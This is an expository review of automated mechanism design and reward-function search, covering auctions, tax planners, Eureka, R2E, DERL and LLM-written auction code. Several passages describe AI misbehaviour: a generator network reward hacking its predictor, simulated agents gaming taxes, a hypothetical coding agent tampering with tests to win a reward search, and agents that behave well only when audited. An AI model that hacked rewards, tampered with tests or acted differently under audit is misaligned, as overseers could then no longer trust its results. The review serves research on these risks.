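The auction that scored 199 was less reliable when it ran alone. It was 99 per cent efficient with traders who bid at random without risking a loss, but 58 per cent efficient with traders who estimated from past offers which new ones would succeed. The standard deviation in the second case was 48 percentage points, close to the maximum possible with that average, so the market must have worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. The auction that scored 191 was at least 98 per cent efficient with both types. The competition score doesn't measure efficiency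 directly, and it came from a mixture of traders, so a rule can score well even if it fails with one type.

The participants could leave a bad market, and most could adapt their offers, but none could invent a new strategy to exploit an evolved rule. The search was similarly limited to combining and tuning components that people had supplied. In more recent searches, language models write new rules.

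### Computing a mechanism directly

A designer who knows what agents might want can sometimes do without trials. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced automated mechanism design, which treats the choice of mechanism as an optimisation problem. Each agent has a type, meaning its private information, from a known list. For each combination of reported types θ, the mechanism selects outcome o with probability x(o | θ). The computer chooses these probabilities so as to

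maximise Σ P(θ) · x(o | θ) · W(o, θ),

where the sum covers every combination of types and every outcome, P(θ) is the probability of the combination, and W is the value to the designer.

Honesty enters as a set of constraints. For every agent i, every true type θᵢ and every possible lie θᵢ′,

Σ x(o | θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(o, θᵢ) ≥ Σ x(o | θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(o, θᵢ).

Here uᵢ is the agent's payoff, θ₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' reports, and the sums are over outcomes. The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it tells the truth, and the right side is its expected payoff if it lies. Everything except x is a known number, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. By the revelation principle, the designer can require honesty without ruling out any result that other rules could achieve.

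Suppose an AI agent asks its principal for a computer to run a job. Half of its jobs are urgent and half are routine, and only the agent knows which is which.

| Outcome | Value if urgent | Value if routine | Cost to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machine | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Slow machine | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent cares only about the value, while the principal cares about the value minus the cost. If the principal knew which jobs were urgent, she would give those the fast machine and routine jobs the slow one, for an average gain of 3.5. But if she relied on the agent's reports to do this, the agent would call every job urgent, since a routine job is worth 3 on the fast machine and 2 on the slow one. Without lotteries, her best option is to give every job the slow machine, for a gain of 2.

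The linear program finds a better rule. A job reported as routine gets the slow machine, and a job reported as urgent gets the fast machine with probability 2/3 and otherwise no machine. Lying about a routine job now brings 2/3 × 3 = 2 on average, the same as honesty, and the principal's average gain rises to 2.67. She has to stick to the rule, though, because if she gave the slow machine to urgent jobs that didn't get the fast one, lying would again bring more than honesty.

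Conitzer and Sandholm proved that lotteries also make the computation easier. When payments are impossible, finding the best mechanism without lotteries is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. If lotteries are allowed and the number of agents is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of agents is still an obstacle because the mechanism needs a set of probabilities for every combination of reports, and ten agents with ten possible types each can make ten billion combinations.

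This method treats agents as fully strategic within the model, because its constraints cover every lie on the list. The constraints don't cover types the designer left out, or agents that gain in some way other than by misreporting. If the designer gets the payoffs wrong, the mechanism could still reward lying.

Five years later, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed a more gradual method, which Phelps and colleagues compare to their own. It starts with a naive mechanism, looks for situations where an agent would gain by manipulating it, changes the rules to remove the gain, and repeats. Real auctions often develop this way. When bidders learn to wait until the last moment, the organiser may bar anyone who didn't bid early from winning late. The process may never remove every opportunity for manipulation.

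### Designing by gradient

Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, illustrates the difficulty of writing good rules by hand with households that want to pay for a shared swimming pool. They could split the cost equally and cancel the project if anyone refuses. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, but one reluctant household can stop the pool. With ten households, a total cost of 1 and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone would agree only about 35 per cent of the time, although the pool would almost always be worth building. A better rule would charge more to households that value the pool more, without giving them a reason to understate its value. Wang searched for such rules using evolutionary search and neural networks, which avoid the need to list every combination of valuations the households might report.

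A neural network can represent an auction by taking bids as input and outputting the winners and payments. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) credit Paul Dütting and others with introducing this approach in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*. The network's structure rules out impossible allocations and negative payments, while training penalises any gain from lying, much as in the loss function that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The penalty makes lying only approximately unprofitable, whereas a linear program can enforce the constraint against profitable lying exactly.

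Deep Incentive Design extends the method from auctions to games in general. One network, the generator, takes a description of a problem and outputs payments or taxes. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the players will behave under them. The program scores the predicted behaviour and works backwards through the second network to find how the payments should change. It then updates only the generator. After training, the generator can handle new problems without another search.

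This works only if the players' behaviour changes smoothly, but in the earlier bonus example it jumped at a bonus of 4. Thoma and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting players forgo a gain of up to 0.01 and choosing the most random of the equilibria this permits. In the bonus example, the agent would then make an effort half the time at a bonus of 4 and 95 per cent of the time at 4.4. This removes the jump but leaves a long downward slope before it, so a gradient method would climb only if it started from a bonus above about 3.55. Thoma and colleagues argue that training one generator on many problems helps it escape such traps.

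They use correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they see the recommendation. The contract task is a hidden-action problem with two agents, each with up to 16 actions. In another task, players choose machines for their jobs, and a designer sets taxes so that the busiest machine finishes sooner.

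The researchers scored the results twice, once with the network's predictions and once with a solver that calculates the equilibrium almost exactly. The percentages measure how often the intervention did no harm.

| Task and type of equilibrium | Scored by the network | Scored by the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated: principal's gain | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| Contracts, coarse correlated: principal's gain | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
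| Scheduling, correlated: change in finishing time | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated: change in finishing time | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |

With correlated equilibria, four-fifths of the principal's apparent gain disappeared when the solver was used to check the contracts, and 48 per cent of the contracts left her worse off than having no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator exploited errors in the second network. If so, the designer's own program was reward hacking, because it found contracts that work on predicted players but not on strategic ones. The researchers suggest continuing to train the second network on the games the generator produces. The generator's contracts were still a useful starting point for an ordinary local search, which adjusted them using the solver and raised the average gain from 0.05 to 0.29.

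### Taxes and contracts for agents that learn

In many settings, nobody can write down the agents' game in a table. Researchers can instead train the agents in a simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the agents try actions and repeat those that earn more reward. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues (2022) used this approach for income tax in *The AI Economist*. In their simulated world, agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. One of the planner's scores is total productivity multiplied by a measure of equality.

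Each agent learned to maximise its own payoff, which rose with income and fell with work. Some discovered that they could pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes across tax periods. The planner still did well because it was learning from agents that gamed its taxes.

When a planner and agents train together, there is a risk that each side adapts to the other's mistakes, which spoiled Phelps's early experiments. Zheng and his co-authors reduced this risk by first training the agents without taxes and then phasing the taxes in. In a simple one-step economy, the planner found the tax that is optimal in economic theory. In the larger simulated world, a 2020 version of the work reported a score 16 per cent higher than under a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Thoma and colleagues caution that agents in such simulations may not have reached an equilibrium,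 so with longer training they might have found more ways to avoid tax.

The 2020 work also tested the taxes on people, who played a simplified version of the game for money. A schedule from the AI planner did about as well as the Saez formula on equality and productivity, so the planner's 16 per cent advantage among simulated agents didn't carry over to people. The schedule did better than the formula on a measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes.

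Training new agents for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so it helps to test as few candidates as possible. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. The paper tested this in a game called Clean-up, in which harvesters collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning benefits everyone but earns nothing by itself. The principal could add up to five cleaners to a group of five harvesters and pay the cleaners with a tax on the harvest.

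A contract had to leave the harvesters at least as well off as before and give the cleaners a return of at least zero. The researchers ran the search with five random seeds, testing only 20 contracts each time, ten of them to initialise the statistical model. The best contract hired all five cleaners and set a tax of 4 per cent. Each harvester's return rose 65 per cent, from 30.27 without cleaners to 49.96, while the cleaners got 0.28, barely above the minimum.

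The agents were strategic, since they learned in their own interest under each contract, but training may have stopped before they reached their best responses. The comparison also combines two changes, because the original group had neither a tax nor any cleaners. It shows that hiring cleaners and paying them through a small tax is better than leaving the river dirty, but not how much the choice of tax rate mattered or whether Bayesian optimisation found a good contract faster than random testing would have. The payment to the cleaners was small because the principal's objective was to maximise the return of the whole system, and Molina Concha and colleagues didn't constrain the search to divide that return fairly.

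### Letting people supply the score

The designer of a tax or contract has to decide how to weigh equality against productivity. In *Human-centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI*, Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues (2022) left that decision to the participants in their experiment. Groups of four people played an investment game in which each could keep their money or put some into a common fund, which then grew by 60 per cent. If the fund is split equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. The search looked for a better rule for dividing the fund, scoring each rule by the share of votes it would win.

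The researchers first recorded people playing and voting, then trained neural networks to imitate them. They used reinforcement learning with these simulated players to find a rule that would beat rival rules in a vote. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rule designed by humans, and a majority voted for the AI's rule. That rule partly made up for differences in starting wealth and gave little to players who contributed little.

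The human players could act strategically and had money at stake, whereas the simulated players reproduced patterns from recorded games and couldn't work out how to exploit a new rule. The final test with people was therefore essential, though it might have missed tricks that players would discover after many more games. A majority vote is also an imperfect measure of what is good for a group. If one player starts rich and three start poor, a rule can win by three votes to one however badly it treats the rich player.

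*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Koster and colleagues, 2022) removed Democratic AI's need for rival rules by having the mechanism compete for votes against copies of itself. Participants experience two versions and say which they prefer, and the program changes the mechanism to make it more likely to win the next vote. The method doesn't assume that people are rational or that the designer knows what the goal should be. In a similar investment game, people preferred the resulting mechanism to a strong existing one. As in Democratic AI, participants could free-ride, so the mechanism had to win votes from people who were also looking after their own interests.

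## Searching for reward functions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses what the agent learns to pursue by setting its reward function, whereas a market designer can only change the rules for traders who already have their own aims. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) found that a learner with limited time and ability can achieve more of the designer's objective under a different reward function than when rewarded for the objective directly, and that a program can find such a function by search.

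### The optimal reward problem

Singh and his co-authors took the idea from evolution. An animal's reproductive success depends on eating, but also on exploring and playing, and animals find all of these rewarding in themselves. The paper calls the designer's objective fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function as

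r* = arg max E[F(h)], with r chosen from a set R.

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns under reward r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the agent's fitness over that history. E averages over environments and chance events. R includes the reward based on fitness alone, so r* can never do worse than that reward. Fitness counts from the agent's first step, including any mistakes, so a reward that speeds up learning has an advantage.

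In one of their examples, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change from one lifetime to the next. The agent is hungry except in the step after it eats, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

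The search tried 3,240 reward functions, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. These were the best values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating has to learn that a drink many steps earlier made the meal possible, whereas the penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

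The small negative rewards for hunger also help, because they make the agent explore. It starts out expecting about zero from every action, so once it has tried an action and received a negative reward, the untried ones look better. A reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else doesn't encourage exploration in this way, which is probably why it did very badly.

In another example, an agent lives for 20,000 steps, and food appears inside boxes only after the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized opening a box less than being hungry and doing nothing. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes, so they could feed themselves as soon as food appeared. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open even longer, which left them eating less. The search rejected these rewards because it measured fitness separately from reward.

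### Rewards that suit a limited agent

The best reward depends on what the agent is bad at. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with an agent that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wanted the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The search could add a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently in the same situation, which encourages systematic exploration.

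The added reward helped when the agent could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, did best when rewarded only for eating. An agent that didn't plan at all acted at random whatever the reward.

In a harder version, the agent couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. The table converts the paper's results into average steps per worm.

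| Agent | Steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 167 |
| Rewarded only for eating | about 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 13 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 9 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than chance. The best reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, so nobody could tell from the weights alone that the designer wanted worms eaten. These weights compensate for this agent's poor picture of the world, and might distract an agent that could see the worm and plan a route to it.

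Sorg et al. conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. If so, this kind of search becomes less useful as agents improve, at least where the designer can write down the objective, and a reward found with a weak agent may be wrong for a stronger one.

### Better ways to search

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the early results as "weak mitigation" of an agent's limits, because those results show only that better rewards exist. Someone still has to find them, and trying every combination of reward values soon becomes impossible. The boxes example has seven relevant situations, so even ten values for each would give ten million reward functions.

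*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) applied genetic programming to the food-and-water problem. As in Phelps's search for a pricing rule, the candidates were small programs that evolution could alter and recombine. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a reward that did better than the best of the 3,240, because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search progressed more slowly for about ten generations, but the final reward was slightly better. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search relatively little. These were early results on one small problem. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) developed the method further.

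Niekum contrasts his approach with reward shaping, an older technique that adds hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. An evolved reward may change that behaviour, because it gives the agent a new problem that is easier to learn. The designer can tell only from the score whether the solution is still what they wanted.

Designers often know which features of behaviour matter but not how much weight to give each. Aleksandra Faust, Anthony Francis and Dar Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, used evolution to tune these weights. For example, a designer might list a robot's speed, balance and energy use, and the search would set the weight of each. Searching over weights is a much smaller problem than searching over programs, but it can't add a feature the designer forgot.

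Evolutionary methods use a finished agent's score, whereas gradient methods use the learning process. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) calculated how an agent's fitness would change with its reward function and updated the reward after each stretch of experience. Sorg, Singh and Lewis also aimed to use the agent's experience during its lifetime in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh (2018) applied the idea to agents that also learn by following a gradient.

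Suppose θ stands for the numbers that determine the agent's behaviour and φ for those that define its reward. One training update changes θ to

θ′ = θ + α · g(θ, φ),

where g is the direction that increases the reward and α is the step size. By the chain rule, the effect of φ on the designer's objective W after this update is

dW/dφ = α · (dW/dθ′) · (∂g/∂φ).

For example, suppose α is 0.1, raising φ by 1 increases g by 1, and W rises by 5 for each unit increase in θ′. Raising φ by 1 then improves W by about 0.5. The designer can adjust the reward while a single agent learns, without training a new agent for every candidate reward.

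The calculation usually covers only the next update or the next few. In the boxes example, the agent's fitness stays at zero for the first half of its life whatever it does, so during that time the slope would be zero and the method would not learn to reward practice. A search that scores whole lifetimes avoids this problem, but each score requires a full training run.

### Language models that write the reward

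People who design rewards for robots usually write them as computer code. Yecheng Jason Ma, William Liang and colleagues introduced a system called Eureka in 2023 that gives this job to a language model. It works in rounds:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment.
2. It writes a batch of reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each of them.
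4. The system selects the reward whose agent did best at the task.
5. The language model receives that reward with statistics from training, and writes a new batch.

A search with five rounds of 16 candidates trains 80 agents. The language model can introduce new reward terms, which isn't possible by tuning a fixed list of weights. It also starts with some prior information about which terms are relevant, whereas evolutionary search finds them by trial and error.

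In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with a newer language model, Qwen3-Max, and compared it with expert rewards written by the researchers who built the tasks. They also tested RF-Agent, which explores possible rewards as a branching tree, and their own system, R2E. The table shows results for six simulated robot tasks, calculated from the paper's averages and scaled so that 0 is the result of rewarding only task success and 1 is the result of the expert reward.

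| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | R2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" running | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Robot dog following speed commands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Quadcopter reaching a target and hovering | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Allegro robot hand turning an object | 1.70 | 1.80 | 2.07 |
| Robot arm opening a drawer | 3.10 | 6.63 | 8.13 |
| Shadow robot hand turning an object | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
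| Average | 1.46 | 2.15 | 2.49 |

Eureka did better than the experts on four tasks, about equally well on one and clearly worse on one. The drawer task raises the averages a lot because the experts' reward for it worked badly. Without it, the averages would be 1.13, 1.26 and 1.36, a much smaller advantage over human designers.

R2E is meant to fix two weaknesses in Eureka. First, Eureka's candidates all come from the same prompt, so they differ only by chance. Second, each round builds on the best reward from the round before, so if a round goes badly, the search loses the better rewards it had already found.

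R2E keeps the five best rewards from the whole search. From the second round on, it asks the language model to play three roles. The Explorer looks for new kinds of reward, the Guardian makes careful adjustments to the current best one, and the Evolver combines two good ones. The Explorer produces 12 candidates in the second round and none in the last, while the Guardian and the Evolver each go from two candidates to eight.

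One of the tasks is to lift a pot by its handles with two robot hands. The first round's rewards all failed. The one printed in the paper includes a bonus for keeping the pot still, which the robot gets in full without touching the pot. Its reward for approaching the target height also fades so quickly with distance that it is almost zero when the pot is far from the target. The Explorer gave the stillness bonus only near the target, made the approach reward stronger at a distance and added a bonus for upward movement. The Guardian then capped the upward bonus and rebalanced the weights, and the Evolver merged the result with another good reward.

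R2E also had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks in the study. However, its advantage depends on settings that the researchers compared on some of the tasks they used for the main results. When R2E kept eight rewards instead of five, its raw score on the drawer task fell from 1.00 to 0.74, below RF-Agent's 0.82.

Several rounds of feedback helped more than a larger number of first attempts. On a pen-uncapping task, R2E succeeded 65 per cent of the time after three rounds of 16 candidates, and 75 per cent after five rounds of eight, although the second search trained fewer agents. The full search of 80 candidates reached 90 per cent. On four consumer graphics cards, a full search took between 46 minutes and about 12 hours, depending on the task.

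### Training the proposer

Eureka and R2E include earlier results in the language model's prompt but never change its weights. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) train the model that proposes rewards as well. Their system, DERL, uses a small language model with half a billion parameters to write reward formulas, and trains it with reinforcement learning to write more formulas like those that scored well.

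The formulas combine a few ingredients that people have supplied. For tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ measure how many of its steps match their stated purpose in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One formula that DERL found is

reward = g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3.

An agent that succeeds with g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0 earns 1.25. Oddly, the formula penalises well-matched steps near the end.

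In each outer step, the proposer usually writes eight formulas and the system trains an agent on each. It scores the agents on problems that it kept out of their training. The proposer's own reward for a formula is

(score − average score of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch.

No gradient passes through the agents' training, so unlike Zheng's method, DERL needs only their final scores.

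Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The agents were language models with 1.5 billion parameters. RLVMR, the strongest earlier method on ALFWorld, uses a hand-designed reward. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Reward | ALFWorld: familiar tasks | ALFWorld: new kinds of task | ScienceWorld: familiar tasks | ScienceWorld: new kinds of task |
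|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four ingredients | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, new formula each round | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

On familiar tasks, the difference between RLVMR and a single DERL formula is within the margin of error. DERL's advantage is clearer on new kinds of task. The version of DERL that changes the formula as the agent improves did far better on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, which fits Sorg's finding that the best reward depends on the agent's limits. Changing the formula barely helped on new kinds of science task.

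In mathematics, the ingredients included a correct answer and a tidy format. Agents rewarded only for correct answers scored 59.1 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while agents trained on the average of the ingredients scored 54.9 per cent. Cheng and colleagues think these agents gave up some reasoning for better formatting. Agents trained with DERL's formula scored 60.5 per cent.

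The final agents had no more training than their rivals, but the search beforehand took between 40 and 128 additional runs. A fair test has to give other search methods the same number of runs. In such a test on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, each method trained 56 agents. The best formula from DERL led to 79.2 per cent correct answers, compared with 76.5 per cent for random search and 77.2 per cent for GPT-4o, an older and much larger language model prompted in the style of Eureka. Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8 per cent.

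GPT-4o's proposals didn't improve from round to round. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its fixed weights, but a lack of information may have mattered more. R2E's language model also had fixed weights, and its rewards improved a great deal, though on different tasks. R2E's prompts included the best rewards from the whole search and details of how training had gone, while GPT-4o was given only the previous round's formulas and their scores.

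The paper prints the formulas from the first four steps of one ALFWorld search. The average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. The average rose mostly because the proposer stopped writing formulas that were invalid or punished success. The formula shown above appeared twice in this search, scoring 0.859 and then 0.898, so differences between the good formulas are hard to distinguish from chance.

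Computation is the main practical obstacle. A system called EvoNav reduces the computation needed by evaluating candidate reward functions in stages. Cheng and colleagues suggest searching for a reward with a small agent and then using it to train a large one. They haven't tested this, and Sorg's results are a reason for caution.

### Where the score comes from

All these searches rely on a score that someone already trusts. The simulator counts the food, measures how far the drawer has opened or compares an answer with the correct one. The designer knows what success is, so the search only has to find a reward that helps the agent learn to achieve it quickly.

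In one test of DERL, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward component for good formatting, so that it penalised agents for following the format. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, and the final agents got 77.8 per cent of the word problems right, compared with 79.2 per cent with the original components. The search could correct the mistake because the score used to judge the rewards was still right. If the sign error had been in that score, as in Zhang and colleagues' definition of fairness, the search would have favoured rewards that made agents fail.

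In alignment, defining the score is the hard part. If a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes, the score can only approximate them. Nobody has a simple test for whether an agent is honest, or whether it would serve its user equally well if no one were checking.

R2E hides its task score from the agents and uses it only to choose between rewards. This prevents an agent from learning to raise the score directly, but the outer loop still selects whichever reward raises it most. Suppose a search for a coding agent's reward scores each agent by how often its programs pass a set of tests, and that 2 per cent of candidate rewards (an invented figure) produce agents that tamper with the tests. A batch of 16 candidates then has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one such reward, and a search over 80 has an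 80 per cent chance. The tampering agent gets the best score, so the search selects its reward.

Reward search has an advantage when objectives are hard to measure, because training an agent can take millions of rewards, whereas the outer loop needs only one score for each finished agent. A principal who couldn't afford to have experts judge every action might be able to pay for a careful audit of 80 agents. The REvolve system was originally designed to get its scores from people, who compared examples of agents' behaviour, although Chang and colleagues used an automated version in their tests.

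A capable agent might behave well only during an audit. Searching for oversight rewards, as in the Princeton experiment with a model and its auditor, is therefore harder than searching for rewards that teach a robot to open a drawer.

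## Language models as designers of rules and training methods

Phelps's search for a pricing rule made new formulas by recombining old ones at random. A language model can make better-informed changes, because its training data covers economics and programming, and its prompt can include the problem and the results so far. Eureka and DERL use language models to write reward functions. Researchers have also used language models to write auction rules, improve another model's instructions, and devise new methods of alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

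Language models propose candidates as programs or text, which people can read. Linear programming produces a table of probabilities and deep learning produces a network's weights, and people can't tell from either why a rule works. An economist can read a ten-line function, test it on difficult cases and perhaps prove something about it. However, a language model may only repeat an answer from its training data, or stick to familiar ideas when the problem needs a new one.

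### Auctions written as code

In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) treat mechanism design as a programming task. The designer leaves one function blank, such as the rule that picks an auction's winner, and a language model fills it in. In each round, the model receives some earlier versions and writes a new one. The framework then scores it in simulated auctions and saves it for later rounds.

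The model's code might reward dishonest bids, so human-written code repairs every candidate rule before scoring. In an auction for one item, bidding honestly is the best strategy if a winner would still win with a higher bid and pays the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose that, given everyone else's bids, a candidate rule awards Ann the item if she bids between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.7. The repair sets her price at 0.7, the point above which she always wins. A bid of 0.45 then no longer wins, so the item goes unsold and the seller earns nothing. Candidates that need heavy repairs therefore score badly. The neural-network auctions described earlier only penalise gains from lying, whereas this repair removes them, apart from rounding errors.

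Liu and colleagues first tried a problem with a known answer. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a seller who wants the most revenue should calculate a "virtual valuation" for each bidder,

r(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where v is the bidder's valuation, F(v) is the probability of a valuation below v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The item goes to the bidder with the highest r, or to nobody if every r is negative. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r(v) is 2v − 1, so the seller should refuse bids below 0.5.

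GPT-3.5 Turbo started from a function that always returned zero and found Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds, trying expressions such as v − F(v)/f(v) along the way. Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the formula within two rounds and explained it by referring to Myerson's theory. When Liu and colleagues deleted the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the prompt, GPT-4o no longer connected the problem to Myerson's theory and had to search as GPT-3.5 had. They acknowledge that recalling a known result would help little with an unsolved problem. The prompt narrowed even GPT-3.5's search by explaining how the auction would use the formula, supplying F and f as ready-made functions, and limiting the code to five lines.

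A second problem left more room for improvement. Four people compete for two identical items, and each wants one. In the standard auction that encourages honest bidding, both winners pay the highest losing bid. With no seller to receive the money, the organiser wants to return as much of it as possible to the bidders. To keep bidding honest, each person's refund can depend only on the other people's bids, and total refunds must never exceed total payments. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, total payments average 0.8, which is the figure used to calculate the percentages in the table.

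| Refund rule | Average total refund | Share of payments returned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed: half the lowest of the others' bids | 0.494 | 62% |
| Evolved code | 0.584 | 73% |
| Evolved code that imitates a neural network | 0.592 | 74% |
| Neural network | 0.625 | 78% |

In one run, the search rediscovered the hand-designed rule after 65 rounds and later found better ones. The comparison favours the evolved rules a little, because the search selected them on valuations from the same distribution as the test, while the hand-designed formula does not depend on that distribution. The neural network returned the most money, so using a readable rule meant returning about four percentage points less. The gap was smaller in an auction with two bidders whose valuations were correlated, where the evolved code earned 0.3857 on average, the same as a refined version of Myerson's auction, and the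 neural network earned 0.3878.

Experts can still misread short programs. Liu and colleagues say that one evolved function assigns the item exactly as an auction with a minimum price of 0.5 would, but earns more because it leads to different payments. However, their repair code calculates the payment from the assignment alone, so two rules that always picked the same winner would charge the same price. The two rules must therefore assign the item differently for some bids, perhaps when there is a tie or a bid of exactly 0.5.

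### What evolved code is worth

A search can also look for situations in which a known mechanism does badly. Erika and Peter, for whom no perfect voluntary mechanism exists, could toss a coin to decide who names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Economists once conjectured that this "random offerer" mechanism always achieves at least half the possible gains from trade. By 2021 they had a counterexample in which the possible gains were about 2.02 times the gains the mechanism achieved.

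In *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolves programs, to look for a worse case. Each candidate was a short program that generated a distribution of the seller's costs, scored by the ratio of possible to actual gains. The search started from an even spread of costs and arrived at a mixture of two power curves, one with an exponent that oscillates. For this distribution the ratio was 2.0749, so the mechanism achieves 48 per cent of the possible gains.

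Cai and colleagues confirmed the ratio with whole-number arithmetic, so it can't come from rounding errors. Anyone can check the example without trusting the language model that found it. Another economist had already proved that the mechanism always achieves at least 1/3.15 of the possible gains, so its true worst case lies between 32 and 48 per cent of those gains. The search worked better when it changed one side of the market at a time. Evolving the buyer's and seller's distributions together was slower and didn't beat the main result. Fixing the new seller's distribution and evolving the buyer's raised the ratio to 2.08.

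Most evolved code doesn't come with such a proof, so it has to be judged by how well it does on new data. Google researchers evolved monitoring probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, and the gains shrank on test data. Another advantage of readable code is that people can improve it. For example, people simplified the new multi-agent learning algorithms that one search had evolved.

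### A coding agent that rewrites another model's instructions

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) used one language model to improve the conditions under which another works. The inner model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes Python programs that play two games. Cleanup is a version of the river-cleaning game in which Molina Concha and colleagues tested taxes. In this version, ten players earn a point for each apple they collect and lose a point each time they clean. In Gathering, four players share apples that regrow on a timer. In both games, players can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival.

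The outer model, Claude Opus 4.6, works as a coding agent, which means that it edits files and runs commands. It can change the inner model's instructions, the feedback the inner model receives, a library of helper functions, and settings such as the number of revisions. Gallego kept the game, the scoring code and the safety checks out of its reach to prevent reward hacking. Each round of the search has four steps:

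1. The coding agent reads the best version so far and the record of earlier attempts, then edits the files.
2. The inner model writes a program, gets feedback on how it performed and revises it, usually two or three times in all.
3. The program plays several games from random starting conditions, which gives a score J.
4. If J is higher than the best score so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous files.

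Gallego used two scores. Efficiency is the total points that all players earn per time step, and the other score is the total earned by the worst-off player. Each game lasted 1,000 steps. Of the 12 runs, eight were on Cleanup, with two for each combination of inner model and score. The other four were on Gathering and were scored only on efficiency.

The next table gives the average results for Cleanup. It includes GEPA, an existing method that improves only the instructions, run for the same number of optimisation steps.

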